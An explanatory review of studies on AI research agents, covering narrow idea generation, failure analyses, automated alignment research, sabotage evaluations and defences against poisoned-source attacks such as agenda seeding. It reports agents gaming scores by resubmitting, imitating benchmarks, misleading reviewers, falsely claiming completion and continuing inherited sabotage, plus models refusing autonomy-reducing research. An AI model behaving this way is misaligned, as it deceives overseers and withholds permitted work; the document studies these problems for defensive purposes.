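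The agent's brief listed several directions that the agent never proposed on its own initiative, including learning from a larger model, training in stages of increasing difficulty, attending only to the most relevant channels, and repeating runs to see how much the results depended on chance. It kept proposing changes close to whatever had worked last, a habit that Safdar and Saadeldin call success-chasing. When the researchers later put five example directions in the brief and demanded bold ideas, the agent tried versions of all five, so it was able to pursue them but didn't choose to without being prompted.

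In the final phase, the agent adapted a compressed form of attention from a published paper and gained 0.26 points. Its next five experiments all varied that component, and all failed. During this period, the agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, but each time it proposed another variation.

Safdar and Saadeldin divide these habits into those that their workflow imposed and those that came from the model:

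| Behaviour | Role of the workflow | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always building on the current champion | Primary | Minor |
| Never developing several designs in parallel | Primary | None |
| Keeping or discarding each change by comparison with one champion | Primary | None |
| Adjusting one setting step by step to find its limit | Moderate | Minor |
| Changing settings when it could have changed the structure | Moderate | Moderate |
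| Avoiding risk after a bold idea failed | None | Primary |
| Relying on familiar papers | None | Primary |

They conclude that the workflow mattered at least as much as the model. This is a judgement from reading a single run, since they didn't try the same agent under another workflow. The entry on risk is debatable. The workflow allowed bold ideas but discarded any change that failed to raise accuracy at once, and a radical redesign often needs several adjustments before it improves accuracy. An agent that learned from its own log would have become cautious under this rule, whatever its initial tendency toward risk.

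Some evidence suggests that a different workflow changes the behaviour. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had agents study how a simulated four-legged robot finds its way between obstacles. Their earlier system had drifted towards polishing its best configuration. In the new system, the agent writes a prediction, and a condition under which the prediction fails, on an "experiment card" that it can't edit once the experiment has started. The researchers ran the system twice on 11 lines of research. In one run, the agents could also consult a stored profile of a researcher's tastes before choosing a direction.

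According to the team, neither run drifted. In both, the agents refuted about three quarters of their own hypotheses. The best trained controller came from the run without the profile. Only the agents with the profile explored ways for the robot to adapt after training, so the profile did change what the agents studied. However, both runs used the cards, so the experiment can't show that the cards prevented drift. The researchers had also fixed the 11 lines of research beforehand, which guaranteed some breadth.

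### Failures in 800 runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers many more projects, including the one described earlier in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro dismissed a sound objection to its own data. It tests eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks based on published papers. The agents are told what was known and what remained puzzling, but not how the original researchers solved the puzzle. A separate AI judge reads all the files from each run and labels the failures. On 50 runs, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

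Many of the failures concern the plan. The literature search was too shallow in 54.9% of runs, and in 52.5% the agent designed an experiment that didn't test its hypothesis. In 44.6%, the hypothesis couldn't realistically fail. For example, GLM-5.2 set out to show that research combining three technologies was still an emerging field. It would reject this hypothesis only if more than half of the papers in its collection combined all three, but its narrow search terms matched about 0.67% of them.

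The most common failure came later, when the agent identified a serious flaw in its work but reported its conclusion unchanged. This happened in 82.5% of runs.

The DeepSeek run is the study's example of confirmation bias, and the files show how much the agent did to create the negative result it defended. The signal that the models had to detect had a strength of 0.4 to 1.2 in the agent's easier dataset, and the agent cut this to about 0.15 in the final one.

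In another run, Qwen3.7-max studied how batteries age. It found the published paper on which the task was based, which diagnoses ageing by fitting curves to voltage measurements. It considered a data-based approach but rejected it because it had no dataset ready, and instead built a physical simulation to answer a different question. When the simulation contradicted its hypothesis, the agent reinterpreted the result within the same simulation. In its final review, it criticized a minor number but did not question whether it was studying the right thing.

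Such cases are hard to count because, as the paper points out, an agent that never considers a second hypothesis leaves nothing in its files for a judge to compare with the first. The study's standard is also somewhat unfair because it partly measures the agent against the original paper's approach, even though the task left the method open.

### Ideas that stay near their starting papers

A single project can't show whether agents narrow a whole field. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They used five idea-generating systems with five models. Each idea started from five related papers, and every system was instructed to propose something novel. All but the simplest could also search for more literature.

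To measure how far an idea had moved, Tang and Yang computed the cosine distance between its vector and the average vector of the five starting papers. A smaller distance means more similar subject matter. For comparison, they used later human-written papers that cited at least one of the five.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
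| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Share of the next year's most frequent topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

(The human figure in the second row comes from the starting papers, and those in the other rows come from the later papers.)

AI ideas therefore stayed about 21% closer to their starting point than human ideas did. They were closer in all 12 scientific fields and with every system and model. Access to literature helped, since the one system that couldn't search stayed closest, at 0.265. Using a variety of agents would not restore the missing breadth, because ideas from different systems were 0.572 apart on average and ideas from different models 0.570, both below the human figure.

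About 90% of the ideas contained a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. The network agent similarly kept trying variations on a component without reconsidering the component itself.

The human comparison probably exaggerates the gap in distance, because the later authors had read much more than the same five papers, and someone can cite a paper in passing while working on something quite different. A fairer test would give human researchers the same five papers and ask them for an idea on the spot. Four of the five models were also small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, is larger, but its ideas were the most alike (0.518), so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

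### A peak that none of the candidate equations describes

*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) describes a case in which following a standard scientific practice leads to bad choices about what to investigate. When several models fit the existing data, scientists often take the next measurement where those models disagree most, because that measurement will best tell them apart. This works well if one of the models is roughly right.

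Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had to discover an equation by choosing measurements. The true equation was

*y* = *g* · (1 / (1 + *x*₂/2) + 0.279 · exp(−(*x*₂ − *c*)² / (2 · 0.149²))) + noise

where *g* = 10*x*₁ / (5 + *x*₁), and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08. The first term in the brackets is a smooth decline as *x*₂ goes from 0 to 10. The second is a narrow peak centred on *c*, which covers only 7% of that range. The agents started with four measured points, none of them in the peak. A third input had no effect.

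In this example, *x*₁ = 40, so *g* = 8.89, and the peak is at *c* = 5. The agent has two candidate equations. Curve A, 8.89 / (1 + *x*₂/2), is the true equation without its peak. Curve B, 8.60 / (1 + *x*₂/2.1), is invented here for illustration.

| *x*₂ | Curve A | Curve B | Disagreement, in units of noise | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.89 | 8.60 | 3.6 | 8.89 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 4.40 | 0.5 | 4.44 |
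| 5 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 0.05 | 5.02 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 0.1 | 1.48 |

An agent that measures where the curves disagree most will choose *x*₂ = 0. At *x*₂ = 5, both curves are wrong by 31 units of noise, but they are wrong in the same way, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Measuring at 0 may eliminate curve B, but the agent will then propose another slight variation of curve A. Smooth curves of this kind are steepest near 0, so the new pair will probably disagree most there too.

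The agent could escape if one of its candidates included a peak, but the ranking of candidates works against this. Cang ranked the equations by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = χ² + *k* ln *N*

Here χ² measures how badly the equation fits, *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *N* is the number of measurements, and lower scores are better. A peak needs three extra parameters, for its height, position and width. After four rounds, an agent has 24 measurements, so adding a peak raises the score by 3 × ln 24 ≈ 9.5 points. If none of those measurements lies in the peak, the better equation, which includes the peak, fits no better than the smooth one and ranks below it. Measuring a single point at the top of the peak twice would reverse the ranking by adding about 2 × 31² ≈ 1,900 to the χ² of curve A.

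Each agent had 12 rounds and chose two points per round. Points chosen at random would hit the peak region at least once in 1 − 0.93²⁴ ≈ 82% of trials. Over 32 trials with peaks in different places, Sonnet chose a point in the peak region in 19 (59%) and found the correct equation in seven. GPT-6.1 Sol hit the region once and never found the equation. A simple rule that always measured the middle of the widest gap in *x*₂ hit the region in all 32 trials, although it relied on prior knowledge of which input mattered.

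Cang didn't tell the agents to measure where the leading equations disagreed most, but scored afterwards how closely they had done so. GPT-6.1 Sol's median score was 0.92 and Sonnet's was 0.48, where 1 means measuring exactly at the point of greatest disagreement. By then GPT-6.1 Sol was usually distinguishing between curves that differed by less than the noise in a single measurement.

This comparison doesn't prove that following disagreement caused the failures, because the two models differ in many other ways. Sonnet missed peaks for a simpler reason, which is that it tended to choose whole numbers. It entered 19 of the 23 peak regions that contained a whole number, but none of the nine that fell between two. Giving one model explicit instructions to follow or ignore disagreement would separate the causes.

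The agents had much less trouble revising an equation. In a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet solved all ten in which it measured at least three different positions inside the peak region. Cang suggests spacing early measurements widely, then concentrating on anomalies.

An agent doing web research can make the same mistake. The school district's agent might have two estimates of the electric bus's running costs that assume different electricity prices, and sensibly search for electricity prices next. If both estimates leave out the effect of cold weather, comparing them won't lead the agent to search for it.

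### Good choices within a task and across a field

Agents do much better when a task has a measurable goal. Kirgis and colleagues list several evaluations in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, for example by making a small language model train faster. The agent still has to choose which change to try next, so its success suggests that it chooses well, or at least that it can try enough changes to make up for poor choices.

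Someone else chose the goal, though, and picking a worthwhile project is a different skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton found little sign of it in the models they tested. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then asked models which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The benchmark has 92 pairs, and an expert's estimated accuracy is 77%. Claude Fable 5 reached 60%, narrowly better than guessing, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

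One cause was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. A defence that keeps an agent close to its root query might reinforce this tendency.

The 77% figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher had a strong and confident preference. When pairs were not selected for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded.

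Even an agent that chose excellent projects could narrow a field, because efficiency describes one project and breadth describes many. Suppose 20 teams can each pursue one of ten directions. The most promising has a 30% chance of leading to a discovery and the other nine have 10% each, independently of one another. Teams working on the same direction succeed or fail together. (These numbers are invented.) If every team asks the same agent and gets the best answer, each has a 30% chance of success, but so does the whole field. If the teams spread evenly over all ten directions, the average team's chance drops to 12%, while the chance of at least one discovery rises to

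1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 73%

The agent's advice is right for each team and bad for the field. A benchmark that scores each run separately can't detect this.

The same difference can occur within a single project. GPT-6.1 Sol's measurements were nearly ideal for choosing between the equations it already had, but it solved none of the 32 trials.

None of these studies measures both efficiency and breadth. Researchers could measure both in one model by running it many times on the same broad question, recording how much computing each run used, and counting how many different directions the runs explored.

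## What a corrupted research agenda would do to automated alignment research

In most fields, researchers can neglect a good question for years and only delay progress. Neglect may do more harm in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers may rely on alignment findings to decide whether a powerful new system is safe to release, and the answer to a neglected question could have convinced them not to release it.

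AI companies hope to hand over much of the research on making AI systems safe to automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and run such research. These agents might sabotage the research on purpose, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that even agents with no such intention could produce a large body of convincing research that supports the wrong conclusion.

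### How honest research could give false assurance

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. Human researchers and many copies of the current agent study its successor and estimate the probability that the successor is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the successor, which helps to assess the agent after it. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because the developer would at least know about that failure.

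The plan needs an estimate that is both low and accurate, and producing one involves tasks that are hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues define these as tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task with unclear criteria can still be easy to supervise if people judge it well. For example, it is difficult to specify what makes a picture show a bus, but people easily recognize one. It is much harder to judge what an honesty test implies about how a model will behave when the stakes are high, and nobody can safely check by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm.

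Agents will probably make systematic errors on such tasks. Developers train them partly on human approval, which won't remove the kinds of mistakes that human judges consistently overlook, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Human researchers make unnoticed mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. An agent may make an error that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Agents also give reviewers far more to read, and may one day rely on arguments that people can't follow.

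Other sciences correct such errors by trying again. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. An 1887 experiment undermined this belief, and in 1905 Einstein published the theory that replaced it. That 18-year delay was tolerable in physics, but in alignment, an overoptimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. Agents would therefore have to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, and Bowkis and colleagues see unsolved problems in both main approaches to training them for this. One is to train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. The other is to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check.

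This argument depends mainly on the claim that alignment researchers can't learn by trial and error, which doesn't hold for every system. Developers learn from the failures of current models, whose misalignment Bowkis and colleagues describe as often easy to catch. The claim applies once a single missed failure would be catastrophic, and nobody knows when that will be. Bowkis and colleagues also don't measure how often automated research misleads people in this way. Their examples of current misbehaviour are ones that testers caught. For instance, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

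### A gap that appears in no single paper

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on assessments that fail because some of the papers behind them are wrong or because researchers combine correct papers wrongly. They add in a footnote that steering the research as a whole, including judging whether it is broad enough, is another important task that is hard to supervise. If the steering goes wrong, which would be plan-level corruption across a whole research programme, the assessment can mislead even when every paper is correct.

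Suppose a new model could be dangerous in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 5%. (These numbers are invented.) Agents study nine of the dangers, find nothing alarming, and lower the probability of each to 0.5%. Nobody studies the tenth, which might be how the model behaves after weeks of unsupervised work. An assessment that covers only the nine puts the total risk at

1 − 0.995⁹ ≈ 4.4%

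while the risk including the tenth is

1 − 0.995⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 9.2%

More research on the same nine dangers makes the assessment worse in relative terms. If it lowers the risk from each to 0.05%, the reported risk falls to about 0.45%, but the full risk is still 5.4%, or 12 times as high.

We have some reason to expect gaps of this kind. AI-generated research ideas stay closer to their starting papers than human ones do, and most models tested on the TASTE benchmark did no better than chance at predicting which safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Agents may also come to design the measures other agents use to judge progress. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a flaw in such a measure would spread to all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

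### Ten studies with the same mistake

Even on a question that agents do study, many papers may be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰ (one in ten billion) if their errors are independent, but it can be as high as one in ten if the errors share a cause.

A small shared cause can produce most of this damage. Say there is a 1% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, which would make every one of them wrong. If the assumption is true, each study independently has a 9.1% chance of being wrong, so its overall error rate is still 10%. The chance that all ten are wrong is now about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if their errors were fully independent. But the errors of any two studies have a correlation of only about 0.09, so someone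 who compared the studies in pairs could easily miss the connection.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which ten papers all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They think agents' errors may be more correlated than human researchers' errors, because copies of a model share weights and training, but they don't test this. Sycophancy and anchoring are plausible causes of correlated errors, and could lead many agents to ask the same questions as well as reach the same wrong answers.

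An agent could pick the few papers that matter most, which would avoid combining hundreds. But the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice of papers, which is also hard to supervise.

### What agents achieve when a benchmark decides

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports encouraging results from a study at Anthropic in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

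Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They began with a shared survey of the literature. Each agent then repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could see each other's results. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

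closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If training raises a model's honesty score from 40% to 85%, the method has closed 0.45/0.60 = 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 75% of the gap on one benchmark and 12% on another gets √(0.75 × 0.12) = 30%, compared with 43.5% under an ordinary average. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets zero overall, even if it improves the others.

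Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up when another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

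Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The paper acknowledges that the comparison favours the agents. The humans submitted a single idea without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The human results were also weak for three of the seven failures, where no idea both improved the safety score and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities.

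In the experiment most relevant to plan-level corruption, Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times with a human idea to start from and 30 times without one, and performance was similar. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. This is evidence that the agents can choose a method about as well without human guidance, at least when they can test many methods quickly. It is weak evidence about whether they would choose the right problems, because people had already selected the ten failures and the benchmarks. The agents with human ideas were also free to abandon them after a fair try.

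The agents mostly chose the same techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. On power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. Broader exploration wasn't associated with higher scores, so this uniformity did no visible harm. But it would matter if the popular technique had a flaw that the benchmarks don't detect, since almost every method would then share it. Such a flaw could enter through the literature survey, which all five agents read before they start. In a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is only suggestive.

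### Why benchmarks make this work safer, and what they miss

The agents in this study submitted trained models, so nobody had to judge whether an agent's argument was convincing. The agents never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method before they knew its result and couldn't change the description afterwards. A separate monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. These measures remove many opportunities for the unnoticed errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

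A blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. This is a little too strong, because fallible humans choose the benchmarks, and that choice had a large effect. When the agents worked on one benchmark instead of several, their improvements didn't generalize.

Agents also can't make progress on a failure that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues mention failures too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, and failures that might appear only after an agent has worked for days. Such failures resemble the unstudied tenth danger. The team checked general abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged other abilities. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training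 on other tasks.

An early test came closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticize, in which a model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive, but the score came from the same kind of automated audit whose results Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve, and it covered only the ten failures.

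A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), even though the agents were closely supervised. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases fall into more than one group). None of the paper's reported methods came from cheating. These are faults of execution, and the monitor could recognize them because the rules were explicit, whereas no comparable rule defines a neglected research question.

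### Automating the easier research first

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a broader case for automation in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Human researchers are slow and scarce, so safety research will fall behind if AI speeds up only the development of more powerful systems. Carlsmith suggests aiming first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such a system wouldn't have to be superhuman, which should make its work easier to check.

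Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, as in Anthropic's study. Empirical work resembles ordinary science, where researchers argue about what a result means but can run another experiment. People can evaluate conceptual work, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, only by thinking and arguing about it. Humans have a good record of evaluating ordinary science but a weak one with conceptual work. Carlsmith therefore favours having automated researchers work on empirical questions early. They could run a huge number of experiments on how to supervise AI and how to read a model's internal workings, and the results would make it safer to automate conceptual research later.

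This answers part of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, but Carlsmith counts research agendas, safety assessments and choices between empirical projects as conceptual work. So both see the choice of questions as hard to evaluate. They differ more on whether people can keep control of that choice while agents do the experiments. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developing expert-level AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

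Bowkis and colleagues point out that experiments which look well defined require many small judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to test it in and how to interpret the results. People could officially set the agenda while agents made most of these decisions. Whether this happens will depend partly on how well people can follow the agents' work.

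### Three runs that were hard to read

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), a report by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, suggests that it is already difficult to keep track of what the agents are doing. In the team's system, four to six Claude agents usually work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings. A hidden test scores each finding, and a leaderboard shows the results. To understand an agent's aims, the researchers copy its conversation partway through and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would act differently without the competition. The answers aren't fully reliable, since a model can lie, but they led the team to behaviour it had missed.

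In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in missing members of a set. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done useful work. But the conversations showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another was optimizing directly for the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions to benefit from random variation in the scores. The team suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

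In another run, the agents had to build a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers) that would survive further training. The scoring test turned out to be too easy and soon couldn't distinguish between good methods. The agents designed harder tests, improved their methods against them, and reached a result that the team considers correct and useful. This was the most successful of the three runs, but it was hard to follow because the agents' language became more and more obscure. One title began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0".

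The backdoor run is the best evidence here that agents can sometimes make good choices about what to investigate. The team thinks the agents could pursue the task's purpose because they had no score left to chase. A repeat run went much the same way. But both runs had the same clearly stated goal, so they don't show that agents could set a good agenda for a whole field.

The third task was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting the opinions of Claude, the model they use. Other language models graded the post inconsistently, giving the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had found that they could raise their best score by resubmitting the same text.

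Resubmitting the same text works because its grades vary. If a text deserves a 5 and its grades have a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten submissions will average about 6.5 and the best of 50 about 7.2. The team asked the agents to try something new, changed the scoring and gave them a researcher's own draft to build on, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. Their original instructions had told them to maximize the score, so in a sense they were obeying. The team adds that asking for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged the agents to cheat.

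A repeat with a different Claude model and more time had the same outcome. Both runs settled on the same main evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a software package for testing AI, although nobody had suggested it. A reader who saw the two posts separately might take them for independent confirmation. This is a small, real case of agents converging on what to investigate despite a change of model, though both models came from the same company.

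Some of the work in the repeat had value. One agent restarted with a fresh context, stopped resubmitting and began to analyse posts from an online forum on alignment. The researcher had dismissed the run and missed this. When the agent lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

A team chose these three runs as illustrations, so they can't show how common the problems are. Most of the cheating was in how the agents carried out their work, but in the blog post run it also changed the research agenda, because agents that resubmit old text stop looking for new evidence.

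### Would a model sabotage safety research on purpose?

The agents at Arcadia Impact and Anthropic cheated to get better scores, not to make AI less safe. AISI has tested directly for the second motive. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the tested model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model plays the user and supplies the results of the tested model's actions. Each scenario combines a purpose, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, with an activity, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor. The scenarios also vary whether the research targets the tested model itself and whether a user is present.

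Souly and colleagues found no clear sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but all the ones people reviewed were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, depending mainly on the purpose of the research. For example, they objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy. Whether the research targeted the tested model itself made no overall difference.

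If agents running a research programme refused certain topics in this way, those topics would get less attention even if nobody sabotaged a study. When a person assigns the task, the refusal is visible, but an agent that sets its own tasks could avoid a topic by never proposing it.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a later round with 297 scenarios. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero cases in 297 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a programme that runs thousands of projects could have dozens of them sabotaged.

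AISI also gave the models records in which sabotage had already begun, a method similar to other researchers' tests of whether an agent inherits goal drift. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage from a record that included reasoning about it, its own reasoning didn't match its output to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why. It also isn't clear that a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that reviewers often miss deliberate sabotage in research records.

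The main difficulty with these results is that models can recognize the tests, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In the earlier round, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason at length first. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

Making the simulation more realistic solves only part of this problem. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary programming tasks in their simulation, even the best model could tell the records from real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were much better at recognizing the sabotage scenarios as simulated, often because the task was unusually sensitive. In the later round, all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. Souly and colleagues point out that models may also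 suspect a test when companies assign such tasks for real, in which case the results would still be informative. But a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice, which no such test would reveal.

AISI assigned the research task in both rounds, so the results are evidence about whether a model would spoil a study, but not about whether it would steer research away from a topic. Testing for steering would require letting the model choose what to research, for example from a list of projects that includes one to make a model easier to correct or replace. If it avoided that project more often when the project was about itself than when it was about an unrelated model, this would be evidence of a self-interested bias in what it chooses to research, even if it perfectly carried out every project it chose.

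## Tests of ways to detect and resist plan corruption

Letting a model choose its own projects could reveal a bias in advance, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular investigation needs other checks. They can inspect the text of the pages the agent read, the queries it wrote, where each question came from, how it handled the evidence, and the finished report. Each check works only if the corruption leaves a trace in the material being inspected, which it sometimes doesn't.

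Most of the direct evidence comes from two experiments. Luo and colleagues tested four defences against agenda seeding, in which the attacker invents a criterion that favours a promoted product, the target. Pan and colleagues tested four defences against FORGE, whose planted documents build up a false story. Luo and colleagues' results for Qwen and DeepSeek, with 160 runs behind each figure, were:

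| Defence | Best product was top pick, no attack | Target was top pick, agenda seeding | Best product was top pick, agenda seeding | Later query named the invented metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Injection detection | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Root-query anchoring | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 54.4% |
| Verification prompting | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% | 56.9% |
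| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 74.4% |

### Commands and odd wording in page text

In injection detection, a second model reads each newly fetched page, and the system discards any page that contains instructions to an AI. When the attacker's pages praised the target and also told AI assistants to recommend it, the detector caught every page with an instruction and discarded no honest ones. The number of runs in which the target reached the top two fell from 11 to zero. But agenda seeding uses no instructions, so the detector let all of its pages through. With the detector on, the recommendations stayed the same and each run used about 69% more tokens.

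A filter can instead screen for unnatural writing. Pan and colleagues tried a perplexity filter, which discards text that a language model rates as improbable. It lowered PRISM, the weighted share of a report's claims that match the attacker's story, from 38.5% to 29.3%, but they used only ten questions, so part of this drop may be chance. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which perplexity filters, safety classifiers and paraphrasing caught none of the manipulation that worked through a text's meaning. Attackers can also avoid unnatural writing by using a language model to write the planted pages.

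Another option is to distrust certain publishers, for example by excluding forums and other user-written sites. This would stop attackers who add a comment to a popular thread, but attackers could still edit other kinds of pages, and the agent would lose first-hand accounts. In the school district's case, bus drivers' forum posts might be the best source on winter range.

### Two versions of root-query anchoring

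Both teams tested a defence that ties new questions back to the root query, and they got very different results.

Pan and colleagues changed how the agent writes its questions. Their version repeats the root query in the prompt at two points: when the agent generates subtasks from what it has found, and when it takes notes and proposes the next questions. This fills a gap in GPT Researcher, which doesn't otherwise repeat the user's question. On the same ten questions, the results were:

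| Defence against FORGE | PRISM | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.500 |
| Perplexity filter | 29.3% | 0.497 |
| Paraphrasing queries | 24.6% | 0.489 |
| Retrieving more documents | 23.9% | 0.506 |
| Repeating the root query | 18.3% | 0.617 |

In the run about nuclear fusion, the share of subtasks that followed the attacker's story fell from 77% to 32%, and the share of retrieved documents that were planted fell from 86% to 38%. Repeating the root query also lowered PRISM in two other agents, from 15.9% to 6.6% in DeerFlow and from 7.5% to 4.0% in Perplexica. Scores in those two agents varied widely between questions, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

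The defence also raised the reports' quality score, which is unusual for a defence. The score compares each report with a reference report, and the undefended agent scored exactly 0.5000, so its own poisoned reports were probably the reference. If so, the defended reports were better than poisoned ones, but the test doesn't show how the defence affects an agent that isn't under attack. The new prompt also asked for questions on different aspects of the topic, such as time, geography and causes, so some of the benefit may come from greater breadth. A control prompt that asks for breadth without repeating the root query would separate the effect of breadth from the effect of repeating the query.

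Repeating the question in every round is probably important. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, gave customer-service agents a correct diagnosis of an earlier failure at the start of a new attempt. The agents followed this guidance at first in almost all of the 173 attempts. By the fifth tool call, they had violated it at least once in 29% of attempts, and by the thirteenth in more than half. A research question differs from a list of corrections, but the result suggests that one reminder at the start of an 80-query run wouldn't be enough.

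Luo and colleagues tested a filter that deletes some follow-up queries after the agent writes them, without changing how it writes them. The filter turns each follow-up query and the root query into vectors and discards the follow-up if the two are not similar enough. They set the threshold so that 90% of follow-up queries survived in runs without an attack. Under agenda seeding, the share of runs with a later query naming the invented metric fell from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the target still won 20.0% of the time.

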